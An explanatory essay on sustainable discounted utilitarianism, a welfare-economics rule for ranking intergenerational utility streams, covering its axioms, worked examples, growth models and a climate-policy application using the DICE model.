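# Sustainable discounted utilitarianism as an answer to objections to discounting

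## The objections to discounting future welfare, and to not discounting it

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) is a rule from welfare economics for ranking possible futures by how well off each generation in them is. The economists Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra named and defined it in 2010. It modifies discounted utilitarianism (DU), the rule economists normally use to weigh costs today against benefits to people not yet born, as in climate policy. Under DU, welfare counts for less the later it comes. SDU keeps that discount when the future is better off than the present, but gives the present no weight when the present is better off.

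Critics of discounted utilitarianism (DU) say that it neglects the future. The obvious alternative is not to discount, but critics say that this demands too much of the present generation. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) is meant to answer both objections.

### Streams, utility and the discount factor

Economists who work on these questions describe a future as a stream, which is an endless list of numbers, one for each generation in order of time. Each number is a generation's utility, a measure of how well off it is. The numbers have to be comparable, so that a 10 means equally good lives for people alive today and people alive in 500 years. This is a severe simplification because, as Greaves (2017) points out in *Discounting for Public Policy*, the standard framework ignores inequality among people who live at the same time and takes the size of the population as given.

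DU turns a stream into a single number by means of a discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. Write u₀ for the utility of the present generation, u₁ for that of the next, and so on. The value of the stream is then

(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

so that each generation's utility shrinks by the factor δ once for every generation that has passed. The (1 − δ) in front has no effect on which of two streams ranks higher. It is there because the weights 1, δ, δ², … add up to 1/(1 − δ), and multiplying by (1 − δ) brings their total to exactly one. The value of a stream is therefore a weighted average of the utilities in it, and a stream that stays at 10 for ever has a value of 10. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, call this normalisation essential, since SDU compares one generation's utility with the value of everything that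 comes after it, and the comparison means nothing unless both are on the same scale.

The formula also has a recursive form, in which the value of a stream is (1 − δ) times present utility plus δ times the value of the stream that begins with the next generation. At δ = 0.9, the present generation has a tenth of the weight and all later generations share the other nine tenths.

Because the discount compounds, at δ = 0.9 a benefit 50 generations away has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the weight of the same benefit now. All generations from the hundredth onward together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. A δ of 0.9 per generation is a mild discount, equivalent to about 0.35% a year if a generation lasts thirty years. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) considers a rate of 2% a year, at which a life that starts 35 years from now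 counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. That is a δ of roughly 0.55 per generation, and after 50 generations the weight is below one part in a trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) observed that at 5% a year, effects on people's welfare next year count more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years.

### Pure time discounting

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether to give welfare less weight only because it comes later, which is called pure time discounting. Chichilnisky and colleagues define it by comparing two lives that are identical except that one is in the future and the other is now. Two other practices are also called discounting, and most critics of pure time discounting object to neither.

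One is discounting goods because later people will be richer. An extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if incomes are growing, an extra unit of consumption adds less to utility later than it does now. It then makes sense to count future goods for less even if everyone's utility counts the same. Economists combine the two considerations in the Ramsey equation, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey:

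discount rate on goods = rate of pure time discounting + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly the usefulness of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. With η = 2, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by about 2%. Greaves collects published discount rates, including 4% a year from a 2005 French government report, which set pure time discounting at zero and assumed growth of 2% and an η of 2. The economist William Nordhaus used 5% in 2008, of which only one percentage point was pure time discounting. The growth term would be negative if unmanaged climate change made later generations poorer than us, and extra goods would then be worth more to them than to us. The growth term doesn't affect the weights in DU's formula, because it concerns how consumption translates into utility, which the numbers in a stream already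 reflect.

The other practice is discounting for the risk of extinction. A generation that never exists has no welfare to count, and Chichilnisky and colleagues defend a rule that weights each generation by the probability that it will exist. If humanity has a one-in-ten chance of ending in each generation, these weights are the same as those of DU with δ = 0.9. But they depend on the actual risk of extinction, so evidence about wars or asteroids could change them, while such evidence has no bearing on pure time discounting. To isolate the ethical question, Dietz and Asheim assume that every generation is certain to exist.

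### The case against discounting

The oldest objection is that pure time discounting treats people unequally because of when they live. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought "our telescopic faculty" was defective, so that people see distant pleasures as smaller than they are. In Greaves's example, nobody could justify the view that the value of curing a headache depends on the year, once the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are held fixed.

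She also reports an argument that does not rely on fairness between people. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and when she lives makes no difference to anyone else. It seems plainly better that she live later. Yet if the delay is three generations and δ is 0.9, DU gives her later life only 73% of the weight, so the later life ranks lower unless it is more than a third better.

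Many people prefer their own pleasures sooner, but Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that this impatience does not justify favouring some people over others because of when they were born. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, holds that pure time discounting might still be defensible in some circumstances. Ramsey himself was less strict about discounting in private. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, he said of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, one cannot tell whether he had changed his mind by 1928.

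Someone who accepts unequal weights may still object to their consequences. Suppose δ = 0.9 and there are two possible utility streams. In one, every generation has a utility of 10, forever. In the other, the present generation has 20 and each later generation has 5% less than the one before. The declining stream drops below 10 after fourteen generations and below 1 after about sixty, and approaches zero. Its value under DU is 13.8, against 10 for the constant stream, so DU recommends the declining stream even though every generation could have had a decent level of utility.

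Once Ramsey adds a discount on utility, his equations imply that consumption in the best plan rises when the return on saving is higher than the rate of pure time discounting, and falls when it is lower. In the second case the return does not make up for the discount, so under DU it is best to consume some of the capital. In a standard model of an economy that depends on capital and an exhaustible resource, this drives consumption to zero even where a constant level could last forever.

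### The case against not discounting

Undiscounted utilitarianism gives every generation equal weight. It has a technical problem because most sums over an endless future are infinite. For example, a stream of 1s and a stream of 2s both add up to infinity. In many cases, one can get round this by adding up the differences between two streams, generation by generation. Ramsey used a similar method. He assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from it.

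Under Ramsey's rule, the amount a community saves, multiplied by the utility of spending an extra pound, should equal the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. He illustrates this with a family that has £500 a year. He puts Bliss at 8 units of utility, the utility of spending £200 at 3, and the utility of an extra pound at that level at about 1/60. Saving £300 then satisfies the rule, since 300/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. The family should therefore save three fifths of its income, which Ramsey conceded was "greatly in excess" of what anyone would normally suggest.

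Later writers turned that concession into an objection. Dietz and Asheim trace it to the economist James Mirrlees in 1967, the philosopher John Rawls in 1971 and the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1999. Arrow, who credited the idea to his colleague Tjalling Koopmans, imagined a world where all goods perish at once, so that nobody can save. Then the first generation, and no other, gets a single chance to invest. Each unit it gives up yields a small amount for every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, the gains from giving up one more unit add up without end and exceed any finite loss to the first generation. Investing more is therefore always better, until the first generation has given up its entire income.

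Under DU, discounting blocks this. If the present generation gives up one unit of utility, the value of the stream falls by 1 − δ. If every later generation gains an amount a, the value rises by δa. The sacrifice is therefore an improvement only if a is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, each later generation must gain more than about 0.11 units for every unit the present generation loses. As δ approaches 1, both the required gain and the weight on the present generation approach zero.

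The undiscounted view can require the first generation to make sacrifices for later ones however poor it is. Suppose it has a utility of 10 and all its successors have 100. It should still go down to 1 if that raises each of them to 100.001. Greaves compares this with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give away most of what they have. She finds the complaint more compelling here because the beneficiaries, instead of being desperately poor, are already richer than the generation making the sacrifice. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income.

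The size of the demand in practice depends on how consumption translates into utility. In *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, Asheim and Buchholz (2003) showed that, in three models of production, any efficient plan in which consumption never falls is the single best plan under some utility function. If extra consumption adds little enough to the utility of the rich, equal weights need not require enormous savings. This is a good reply to any particular savings figure, but it does not help once the utilities are fixed, because a permanent gain in utility, however small, still outweighs any finite loss.

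Allowing for the risk of extinction helps a little more. A risk of 0.1% a year, the rate Nicholas Stern used to discount future utility in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, gives a δ of about 0.97 per generation. A sacrifice of one unit is then justified only if each later generation gains at least about 0.03 units. The required gain is no longer negligible, but a poor generation would still have to sacrifice a lot for small improvements in the lives of rich ones.

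The dispute also matters outside economics, because it bears on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2025) sets out the standard case for longtermism. The first premise of that case includes the claim that future well-being should have no pure time discount, or at most a small one. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) likewise assumes that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2025) starts with total welfare as the measure of value.

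Compromising on the size of δ solves neither problem. At δ = 0.99, the present should give up a unit of utility whenever each later generation gains slightly more than 0.01, even if the present is the poorest generation. A stream that starts at 20 and shrinks by half a percent per generation forever also still ranks above a constant 10. In both cases, the weight on the present is the same whether its people are the best off in the stream or the worst off. A rule that lets the weight depend on who is better off might avoid both problems.

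## How the rule works and the axioms behind it

The axioms behind SDU are older than the rule. Asheim and the economist Bertil Tungodden proposed the central one in a 2004 discussion paper. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006) then used it in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* to describe a class of rules for ranking streams. In *Sustainability and Discounted Utilitarianism in Models of Economic Growth*, Asheim and Mitra (2009) took a rule from that class that differs only slightly from DU, named it SDU and applied it to models of growth. The journal versions appeared in the reverse order, with the SDU paper published in 2010 and the older paper on the axioms in 2012.

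### The formula

Write u₀ for the utility of the present generation and W₁ for future welfare, which is the value SDU gives to the stream that starts with the next generation. The value W of the whole stream is then

W = (1 − δ)u₀ + δW₁, if u₀ is at most W₁

W = W₁, if u₀ is greater than W₁

The first line has the same form as DU's recursive formula. The second line omits u₀, so the present has no weight. The value of the stream doesn't jump at the border between the two cases, because both lines give W₁ when u₀ equals W₁.

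Together, the two lines set the value of the stream to the smaller of the weighted average and future welfare alone. A present generation that is worse off than the future therefore lowers the stream's value, but a better-off one cannot raise it.

Asheim and Mitra add three requirements that DU also meets. The value of a constant stream equals its constant level, raising utilities never lowers a stream's value, and the value of the distant future, discounted back to today, shrinks to zero.

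### Calculating backward

W depends on W₁, which depends on the value of the stream from the generation after that, and so on without end. The calculation therefore starts at a late generation and works back towards the present. In the stream 8, 12, 6, then 10 forever, with δ = 0.9, the value from the fourth generation on is 10. The third generation has 6, which is less than 10, so the stream from there is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. The second generation has 12, which is more than 9.6, so it gets no weight and the value stays at 9.6. The first generation has 8, which is less than 9.6, so the whole stream is worth 0.8 + 8.64 = 9.44. DU gives 9.66 because it counts the second generation's 12.

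Many streams never settle down, and for these Asheim and Mitra pick some distant generation, value everything from that generation on by DU, and work back to the present as above. Picking a later generation can lower the result or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Since the result also cannot fall below the lowest possible utility, it converges as the chosen generation moves later, and the limit is the SDU value.

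If utility alternates for ever between 10 and 5, the stream is worth about 7.6 under DU but only 5 under SDU, the same as a constant 5. In the backward calculation, the 10s never count because they always exceed future welfare, while each 5 moves the value a tenth of the way towards 5, so over an endless stream the value falls to 5. More generally, no stream is worth more under SDU than any later part of itself. A stream that starts at 20 and loses 5% each generation is worth 13.8 under DU but nothing under SDU, because its later parts approach zero.

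For streams that stay within some upper limit, Asheim and Mitra prove that only one function meets all their requirements. Without such a limit, several functions can meet them. For example, with δ = 0.5, the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 8, 0, … is worth 1 under one qualifying function and 0 under another. The backward calculation gives the highest value that any qualifying function assigns.

SDU and DU give the same result when utility never falls from one generation to the next. Future welfare is then an average of utilities that are all at least as high as the present one, so present utility never exceeds it. The first line of the formula therefore applies at every step, which is DU.

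### Which sacrifices count as improvements

Suppose the present generation has a utility of 4 and every later one has 10. With δ = 0.9, as in all the cases below, this stream is worth 0.4 + 9 = 9.4. If the present generation cut its own utility to 2 and thereby raised every later generation to 11, the stream would be worth 0.2 + 9.9 = 10.1. The sacrifice is therefore an improvement under SDU, even though the people making it are already much the worst off. If the same cut raised later generations only to 10.1, the stream would be worth 9.29, and SDU would rank it below the original. These values are the same under DU, so SDU gives a worse-off present generation no extra protection. Under both rules, each later generation must gain at least about 0.11 units for each unit the present generation gives up.

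As Asheim summarises it, SDU weighs the interests of the present and the future against each other only when the present is poorer, and in all other cases it gives priority to the future. The rule therefore does not exempt the poor from sacrificing for the rich.

SDU and DU can disagree when the present is better off than the future. Suppose the present has 10 and every later generation has 4. Under SDU this stream is worth 4. If the present drops to 6 and every later generation rises to 4.01, the SDU value rises to 4.01, even though the present loses four hundred times as much as each later generation gains. Under DU the value falls from 4.6 to 4.209. SDU rules out the reverse change, in which a present generation at 6 raises itself to 10 by taking 0.01 from every later generation.

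SDU can favour the sacrifice even if it leaves the present worse off than later generations. With later generations at 4.01, it favours the change as long as the present keeps more than 3.91. Below that, the present's shortfall relative to later generations outweighs their gain.

Whether a generation is "better off than the future" depends on future welfare, not on the next generation alone. In the stream 5, 3, then 10 for ever, the first generation has more than the second. But future welfare is 0.3 + 9 = 9.3, which is above 5, so the first generation keeps its weight and the stream is worth 8.87. SDU therefore does not protect every generation from a richer predecessor. If the first generation took one unit from the second, the stream would become 6, 2, then 10 for ever. SDU, like DU, counts that as an improvement, because the stream's value rises to 8.88.

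### Hammond Equity for the Future

The axiom that Asheim and Tungodden proposed in 2004 is Hammond Equity for the Future. It concerns pairs of streams in which all generations after the present have the same utility. Let one stream be (a, b, b, b, …) and the other (c, d, d, d, …). If

a > c > d > b

then the second stream is at least as good as the first. The present gives up a − c, everyone later gains d − b, and the present is still better off afterwards. The move from (10, 4, 4, …) to (6, 4.01, 4.01, …) is an example. The axiom doesn't apply if the present starts out worse off or ends up worse off.

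The name comes from a condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. When two people's interests conflict and one is better off either way, it gives priority to the worse-off person's gain, however large the other's loss. Egalitarians who accept this condition have little reason to reject the version for the future, in which the sacrifice also narrows the gap and benefits an unlimited number of worse-off people.

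Utilitarians care about the sizes of gains and losses, but they can accept the axiom too. In the example, the present loses 4 units. The first 400 later generations gain 0.01 each, which adds up to 4, and all the generations after them also gain, with no further loss to the present. Transfers from richer to poorer generations, plus some pure gains, can therefore produce the whole change. Asheim and Mitra report that, given some consistency requirements on the ranking, the axiom follows from the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favors such transfers, and also from Hammond's original condition.

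The utilitarian argument depends on the future being very long and on counting every later generation's gains equally. If only 300 generations were to follow, their gains would total 3 units against a loss of 4, and someone who adds up utilities would reject the change. At δ = 0.9, a defender of DU gives all later generations together nine tenths of the weight. They therefore value the later generations' gain at 0.009 and the present generation's loss at 0.4, and have to reject the axiom.

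SDU's second line follows from the axiom given two further assumptions. The first is continuity, which means that a ranking that holds for every stream in a series also holds for the stream they approach. Hammond Equity for the Future makes (6, 4.01, 4.01, …) at least as good as (10, 4, 4, …), and the same is true when future utility is 4.001, 4.0001 and so on. By continuity, (6, 4, 4, …) is then at least as good as (10, 4, 4, …). The second assumption is that extra utility never makes a stream worse, so (10, 4, 4, …) is also at least as good as (6, 4, 4, …). The two streams must therefore be equally good even though the present has 4 more units in one of them, which is why SDU violates Strong Pareto.

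### How Koopmans arrived at discounting

The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from premises that include no preference for earlier welfare, whereas critics of DU usually treat discounting as an ethical premise in itself. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he started with a ranking of whole consumption programmes over an infinite future and asked what follows if the ranking meets a few simple postulates.

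Koopmans assumed that the ranking is continuous, that at least some changes in consumption affect it, and that there is a best and a worst programme. He also assumed stationarity, which means that if two programmes begin in the same way, dropping the common beginning and bringing everything else forward doesn't change their order. Finally, he ruled out complementarity between periods, so that the value of consuming more in one period doesn't depend on consumption in the others. From these postulates he proved that the ranking must show impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes.

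The step from there to DU uses the last postulate. Its strong form includes a condition that Asheim and colleagues call Independent Present. Under this condition, if two streams differ only in the first two generations, their ranking must not depend on what later generations have. Stationarity extends this to every later pair of neighbouring generations. When no trade-off between neighbours depends on other generations, one can write the value of a stream as a sum with a separate term for each generation. Stationarity also requires each generation's term to be the previous one's multiplied by a fixed factor, δ. This factor must be below one, because otherwise a lasting gain would add up to infinity.

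Critics of DU who reject the conclusion must also reject at least one of the postulates, which is awkward because all of them look harmless.

### The case against Independent Present

Asheim and colleagues show that no ranking can meet both Hammond Equity for the Future and all of Koopmans's conditions, which include Independent Present. Any ranking that meets all of Koopmans's conditions is DU on some scale of utility. If the present falls from 10 to 6, the loss under DU is fixed. As the gain to later generations shrinks toward zero, so does its discounted value, which at some point becomes smaller than the loss. DU then rejects a sacrifice that Hammond Equity for the Future requires it to accept.

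The theorem leaves open which condition should go. Asheim and colleagues single out Independent Present as ethically doubtful, and test it on a pair of choices. In both, the first two generations have either 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. In one choice everyone later has 5, in the other everyone later has 2. The values at δ = 0.9 are:

| Stream | DU | SDU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 5, … | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, … | 4.43 | 4.43 |
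| 1, 4, 2, 2, … | 2.08 | 1.90 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under DU, 1 and 4 is better than 2 and 2 in both choices, as Independent Present requires. Under SDU, 1 and 4 is better when later generations have 5 but worse when they have 2.

It is easy to see why someone might agree with SDU here. When everyone later has 5, the first generation gives up one unit so that the second, which would otherwise be far behind its successors, can gain two. The second generation still has less than they do. When everyone later has 2, all generations would be equal without the sacrifice. Making it leaves the first generation with less than everyone else and gives the second twice as much as those who follow. The sacrifice doesn't affect the later generations in either case, but their level determines whether it brings the second generation closer to them or puts it ahead of them.

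Still, the example will not persuade everyone. A utilitarian can answer that in both cases the second generation gains two units and the first loses one, however well off other people are. An egalitarian can also keep Independent Present by adopting leximin, the rule that puts the worst-off generation first and looks at the next worst-off only to break ties. Leximin prefers 2 and 2 in both choices. It also satisfies Hammond Equity for the Future, as does undiscounted utilitarianism, which prefers 1 and 4 in both.

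The theorem doesn't apply to these two rules because they don't require a single number to represent the value of each stream. Asheim and Mitra wanted to keep that requirement. They also wanted stationarity and some sensitivity to the present generation, which would allow a direct comparison with DU. For someone with those aims, Independent Present is the natural condition to drop. Someone who accepts a ranking without numbers has less reason to drop it, and could also keep Finite Anonymity, which SDU violates.

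### The wider class of rules

Without Independent Present, the value of a stream can still depend only on present utility and future welfare, but the formula that combines them need not be a fixed weighted average. Asheim and colleagues then add Hammond Equity for the Future and call the rules that remain sustainable recursive social welfare functions. A social welfare function assigns a number to each stream, and "recursive" means that this number is calculated from present utility and future welfare.

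Six conditions characterise the class. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and extra utility must never make a stream worse. Two streams with the same present must rank in the same order as their futures, a version of Koopmans's stationarity. Lowering the present generation's utility in an otherwise constant stream must make that stream worse, so the present keeps some influence. The remaining conditions are Hammond Equity for the Future and a limited form of continuity, which applies when the streams approach one that is constant from the second generation on. Asheim and Mitra check that SDU meets all six.

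Under every rule in the class, a present that is better off than the future does not affect the value of a stream, but the rules differ in how they treat a present that is worse off. SDU always gives it the weight 1 − δ, whether it is slightly behind or destitute. Another rule in the class could give it more weight the further behind it is, and so require less sacrifice from a very poor generation than SDU does. Asheim and Mitra chose the fixed weight, which the axioms do not require, because it is tractable and stays close to DU.

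### Chichilnisky's two conditions

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky had earlier taken a different approach to the same problem. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she proposed that neither the present nor the future should have a dictatorial role in ranking streams. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997) gives precise versions of both conditions for utilities that stay within fixed limits.

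A rule is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some generation after which no change in utilities could reverse the ranking. "The present" can therefore be any finite number of generations, however large. DU is such a dictatorship. For example, if utilities lie between 0 and 20 and δ = 0.9, DU ranks a constant stream of 10 above a constant stream of 9. It still ranks the first stream higher, by 9.53 to 9.52, if every generation after the 29th gets 0 in the first stream and 20 in the second. Under SDU, the same change reverses the ranking, because the first stream is now worth 0 and the second more than 9. This reversal occurs however many generations are left unchanged.

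A dictatorship of the future is the opposite, a rule under which no finite number of generations ever affects the ranking. Chichilnisky's example is ranking streams by their long-run average. SDU is not a dictatorship of the future either, because it assigns 9.4 to (4, 10, 10, …) and 9.2 to (2, 10, 10, …), which differ only in the first generation. Every rule in the wider class meets both of her conditions.

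The second condition is weaker than its name suggests. It requires only that the present sometimes make a difference, and SDU satisfies it because the present counts when it is worse off than the future. Chichilnisky's definition of a sustainable preference also requires that a stream rank higher whenever any single generation gains and nothing else changes. SDU does not meet this requirement when the generation that gains is already better off than the future.

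## What the rule recommends in models of growth and climate policy

SDU ranks streams, so a recommendation also requires a model of which streams are possible. In growth models, output depends on capital, and each generation decides how much to consume and how much to leave behind. Utility depends on consumption alone. The examples below use η = 2, where η measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Going from 5 units of consumption to 10 then adds more utility than going from 10 to a million, which implies a fairly strong aversion to inequality between generations.

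### Capital with a fixed return

In the simplest model, each unit of capital becomes A units by the next period, and people can consume these or keep them as capital. With 100 units of capital and A = 1.05, an economy can consume 5 units every period forever and keep its capital intact. *Sustainable growth* (Asheim, 2016) derives formulas for the best path under each of several rules.

Under DU, consumption is multiplied by (Aδ)^(1/η) each period. With δ = 0.9 this factor is the square root of 0.945, so consumption falls by about 2.8% a period. The first generation consumes about 7.8, which is the return of 5 plus 2.8 units of capital. Consumption drops below 5 in the 17th period and keeps falling towards zero, whereas under SDU it stays at 5.

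If A is 1.2 instead, the two rules agree. Consumption starts at 16.1 and grows by 3.9% a period. From the seventh period on, it exceeds 20, the constant level that the economy could have provided.

| Rule | First-period consumption, A = 1.05 | Change per period | First-period consumption, A = 1.2 | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | 2.5 | +2.5% | 10.5 | +9.5% |
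| DU | 7.8 | −2.8% | 16.1 | +3.9% |
| SDU | 5.0 | 0 | 16.1 | +3.9% |

SDU switches from constant consumption to growth at A = 1/δ, which is about 1.11 when δ = 0.9. To see why, suppose everyone consumes the same amount and the present generation considers leaving one more unit of capital, which would let every later generation consume A − 1 more. At δ = 0.9, both DU and SDU require a gain of at least 0.11 for each later generation per unit given up. A return of 0.05 is too low, while a return of 0.2 is high enough.

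Below the border, DU also supports the opposite trade. If giving up one unit now for a permanent gain of 0.05 is not worthwhile, then taking one unit now for a permanent loss of 0.05 is, so the present should consume some of its capital. SDU does not support this trade because it would make the present better off than the future, and the present's gain would then have no weight.

Undiscounted utilitarianism calls for growth even at A = 1.05. The first generation lives on half of what the economy could provide for everyone, and the first 28 generations all have less than 5.

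### Diminishing returns

With a fixed return, growth either lasts forever or never starts. In the Ramsey model, the standard model of economic growth, each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. If output is the square root of the capital stock, then at a stock of 20.25, output is 4.5 and one more unit of capital adds 0.11 to output each period. That return is the border at δ = 0.9, and economists call the stock that gives this return the modified golden rule.

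An economy that starts with 9 units of capital produces 3. Under both rules its first generation consumes less than that, so capital builds up and consumption rises towards 4.5. An economy that starts with 36 units produces 6. Under SDU it consumes 6 forever, while under DU the first generation consumes more than 6 and consumption then falls towards 4.5. Asheim and Mitra prove in general that the best SDU path grows when capital is below the modified golden rule and is constant otherwise. SDU and DU differ less here than in the fixed-return model, because the return on capital rises as capital shrinks, and consumption under DU stops falling well above zero.

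### Capital and an exhaustible resource

The decline doesn't stop in the Dasgupta–Heal–Solow model, a 1974 model of growth that depends on natural resources. Production needs capital, labour and a resource, such as oil, that has a fixed stock. Consumption can still stay constant forever if capital substitutes well enough for the resource, so that each generation uses less of the resource and makes up for it with more capital. In the version that economists use most, this requires capital to have a larger share of output than the resource.

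Under DU, consumption still goes to zero at any δ below 1. On any path that keeps consumption above some positive floor, the return on capital falls towards zero as the resource runs down. Eventually the return is too low to make up for the discount, however small, and from then on DU favours consuming capital.

Under SDU, the best path again depends on how much giving up a unit of consumption now raises the consumption of every later generation. With δ = 0.9, consumption rises at first if this gain is more than 0.11 units. The gain shrinks as capital accumulates and the resource runs down, and once it reaches 0.11, consumption stays constant forever. If the gain starts below 0.11, consumption is constant throughout.

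In all three models, the best path under SDU is also the one DU ranks highest among the paths that never decline. A planner could therefore choose the same path by applying DU and forbidding decline. But when every policy carries some risk of decline, the ban gives no guidance, whereas SDU can still rank the possible streams.

### A comparison of six criteria

Asheim uses these models to compare SDU with five other criteria and a rule from the economist John Roemer. Roemer's rule makes the present generation as well off as possible, provided that wellbeing grows at a fixed rate forever. Asheim supposes that people consider a certain growth rate right in a fixed-return economy with a given A. He sets η separately for each criterion so that all of them select that growth rate. He then changes A, or moves to one of the other two models, and checks what each criterion selects.

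He tests for four properties. A criterion should select exactly one path, and later generations should have no reason to depart from it. No other possible path should be better for someone and worse for nobody. The path's growth rate should respond to changes in the economy. And later generations should not be worse off than the present one.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism, from Stéphane Zuber and Asheim's *Justifying Social Discounting* (2012), discounts generations by how well off they are instead of by when they live. Under the economist Guillermo Calvo's criterion, the value of a whole stream is the lowest of the DU values of the stream from each generation onward. Chichilnisky's criterion, in the form Asheim uses, is a weighted average of the DU value and the level that utility approaches in the long run.

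| Criterion | Fixed return | Ramsey | Dasgupta–Heal–Solow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes only if capital's share of output is high | Passes only if capital's share is high and the resource's is low |
| DU | Later generations worse off if A is low | Later generations worse off if capital is plentiful | Later generations worse off |
| SDU, rank-discounted utilitarianism, Calvo | Pass | Pass | Pass |
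| Chichilnisky | No best path if A is low | No best path | No best path |
| Roemer's growth rule | No usable path if A is low, and growth never adjusts | No path | No path |

Undiscounted utilitarianism fails to identify a best path in the Ramsey model. When output is capital raised to the power α, the rule for saving from year to year requires people to save a fixed share 1/η of output, which is half if η = 2. If α is only a third, saving this much builds up too much capital, and no path is best. Chichilnisky's criterion has no best path either, because it is always better to follow DU's declining path a little longer before turning towards a high long-run level, but never turning is worse.

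Asheim chose the tests and helped to devise two of the three criteria that pass them all. DU fails only the last test, that later generations should not end up worse off, and SDU was designed to achieve something close to this. The test on growth rates is also lenient, because SDU passes even though it selects a path with zero growth for every A below 1/δ. The three criteria that pass select the same path in every case, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer SDU to the other two. The models also leave out risk, changes in population and economies in which decline is unavoidable.

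### The climate study

Dietz and Asheim applied SDU to climate change in 2012, using the 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model. DICE combines a model of economic growth with a simple model of the climate. Production causes emissions, which raise the global temperature, and a damage function converts the warming into lost output. The model treats the world as a single economy and moves in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2395. Dietz and Asheim assume consumption stays constant after that, and they weight each period's utility by its population.

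With Nordhaus's standard values and no climate damage, consumption per head in DICE rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. SDU and DU agree on any stream that never declines, so they can differ here only if things go badly enough for consumption to fall. Dietz and Asheim ran the model 1,000 times for each policy, drawing eight uncertain parameters at random: productivity growth, eventual population, how fast production becomes less carbon-intensive, the stock of fossil fuels, the cost of a technology that eliminates emissions, how fast the ocean absorbs carbon, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and the severity of damage at high temperatures.

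Nordhaus had done a similar risk analysis, and they kept his distributions for the first six parameters. They changed the other two to make catastrophes more likely. The first was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They raised the chance that it exceeds 6.3°C from about 0.1% to 3%, to reflect estimates by climate scientists. The second was the damage function. In Nordhaus's version, 5°C of warming reduces output by only 6%, and it takes about 18°C to halve it. They added a term that grows with the seventh power of the temperature. With this term at its average size, 5°C reduces output by 7% and about 11°C halves it. In the severe case, three standard deviations above the average, 5°C reduces output by a quarter and 6°C halves it.

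They compared business as usual with two policies that cap carbon dioxide, one at 560 parts per million (twice the pre-industrial level) and the other at 420 (one and a half times the pre-industrial level). Under all three policies, the chance that consumption per head falls from one decade to the next is below one in ten in every decade up to 2205. For the first century this chance is almost the same under all three, partly because productivity can fall whatever happens to the climate. In the 22nd century it rises significantly under business as usual and stays roughly steady under the two caps.

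Dietz and Asheim valued each policy by finding the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the stream the policy leads to, and measuring how far this level is above or below the one for business as usual. They discounted utility at 2% a year, which gives a δ of about 0.82 per decade, and assumed that people save a fixed 22% of output. On average, the 560 cap is worth 4.70% of consumption under SDU and 0.20% under DU. The stricter cap is worth 3.83% under SDU but −0.67% under DU, which makes it worse than business as usual under DU.

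These averages depend on a few disastrous runs. For the 560 cap, the gain under SDU is at most 0.72% in 95% of the runs, so fewer than 50 runs out of 1,000 raise the average to 4.70%. The result is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about extreme warming and damage, which Dietz and Asheim describe as largely guesswork.

Dietz and Asheim also varied the discount rate between zero and 5% a year. At zero, SDU and DU give the same values, because only the constant level at the end of the stream counts. As the rate rises, both caps lose value under both rules. They eventually become worse than business as usual under DU but remain worthwhile under SDU, even at 5%. This is their strongest evidence that a planner can discount utility substantially and still have reason to prevent a climate disaster.

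They then optimize emissions cuts and savings in the model, again with a discount rate of 2% a year but with 250 runs. The best plan under SDU cuts emissions at least as much as DU's in every decade, and considerably more in the second half of this century and in the next. Even so, annual emissions keep rising for at least a hundred years under both rules, though much less than under business as usual. At this discount rate, adopting SDU does not by itself lead to drastic cuts.

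DICE has changed since then. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the 2016 version lowered η from 2 to 1.45, and the 2023 version has a new climate module. A lower η gives less weight to the few runs in which people become very poor, so a repeat of the study might find a smaller gap between SDU and DU.

Nobody seems to have repeated it. In the bibliographic index IDEAS, the most recent works citing Asheim and Mitra's paper on SDU date from 2024. Other research on fairness between generations has continued to use DICE. Chichilnisky and two colleagues compared her criterion with classical utilitarianism in 2018, and Fries and Quante (2023, last revised 2025) study how the costs and benefits of climate policy fall on different generations.

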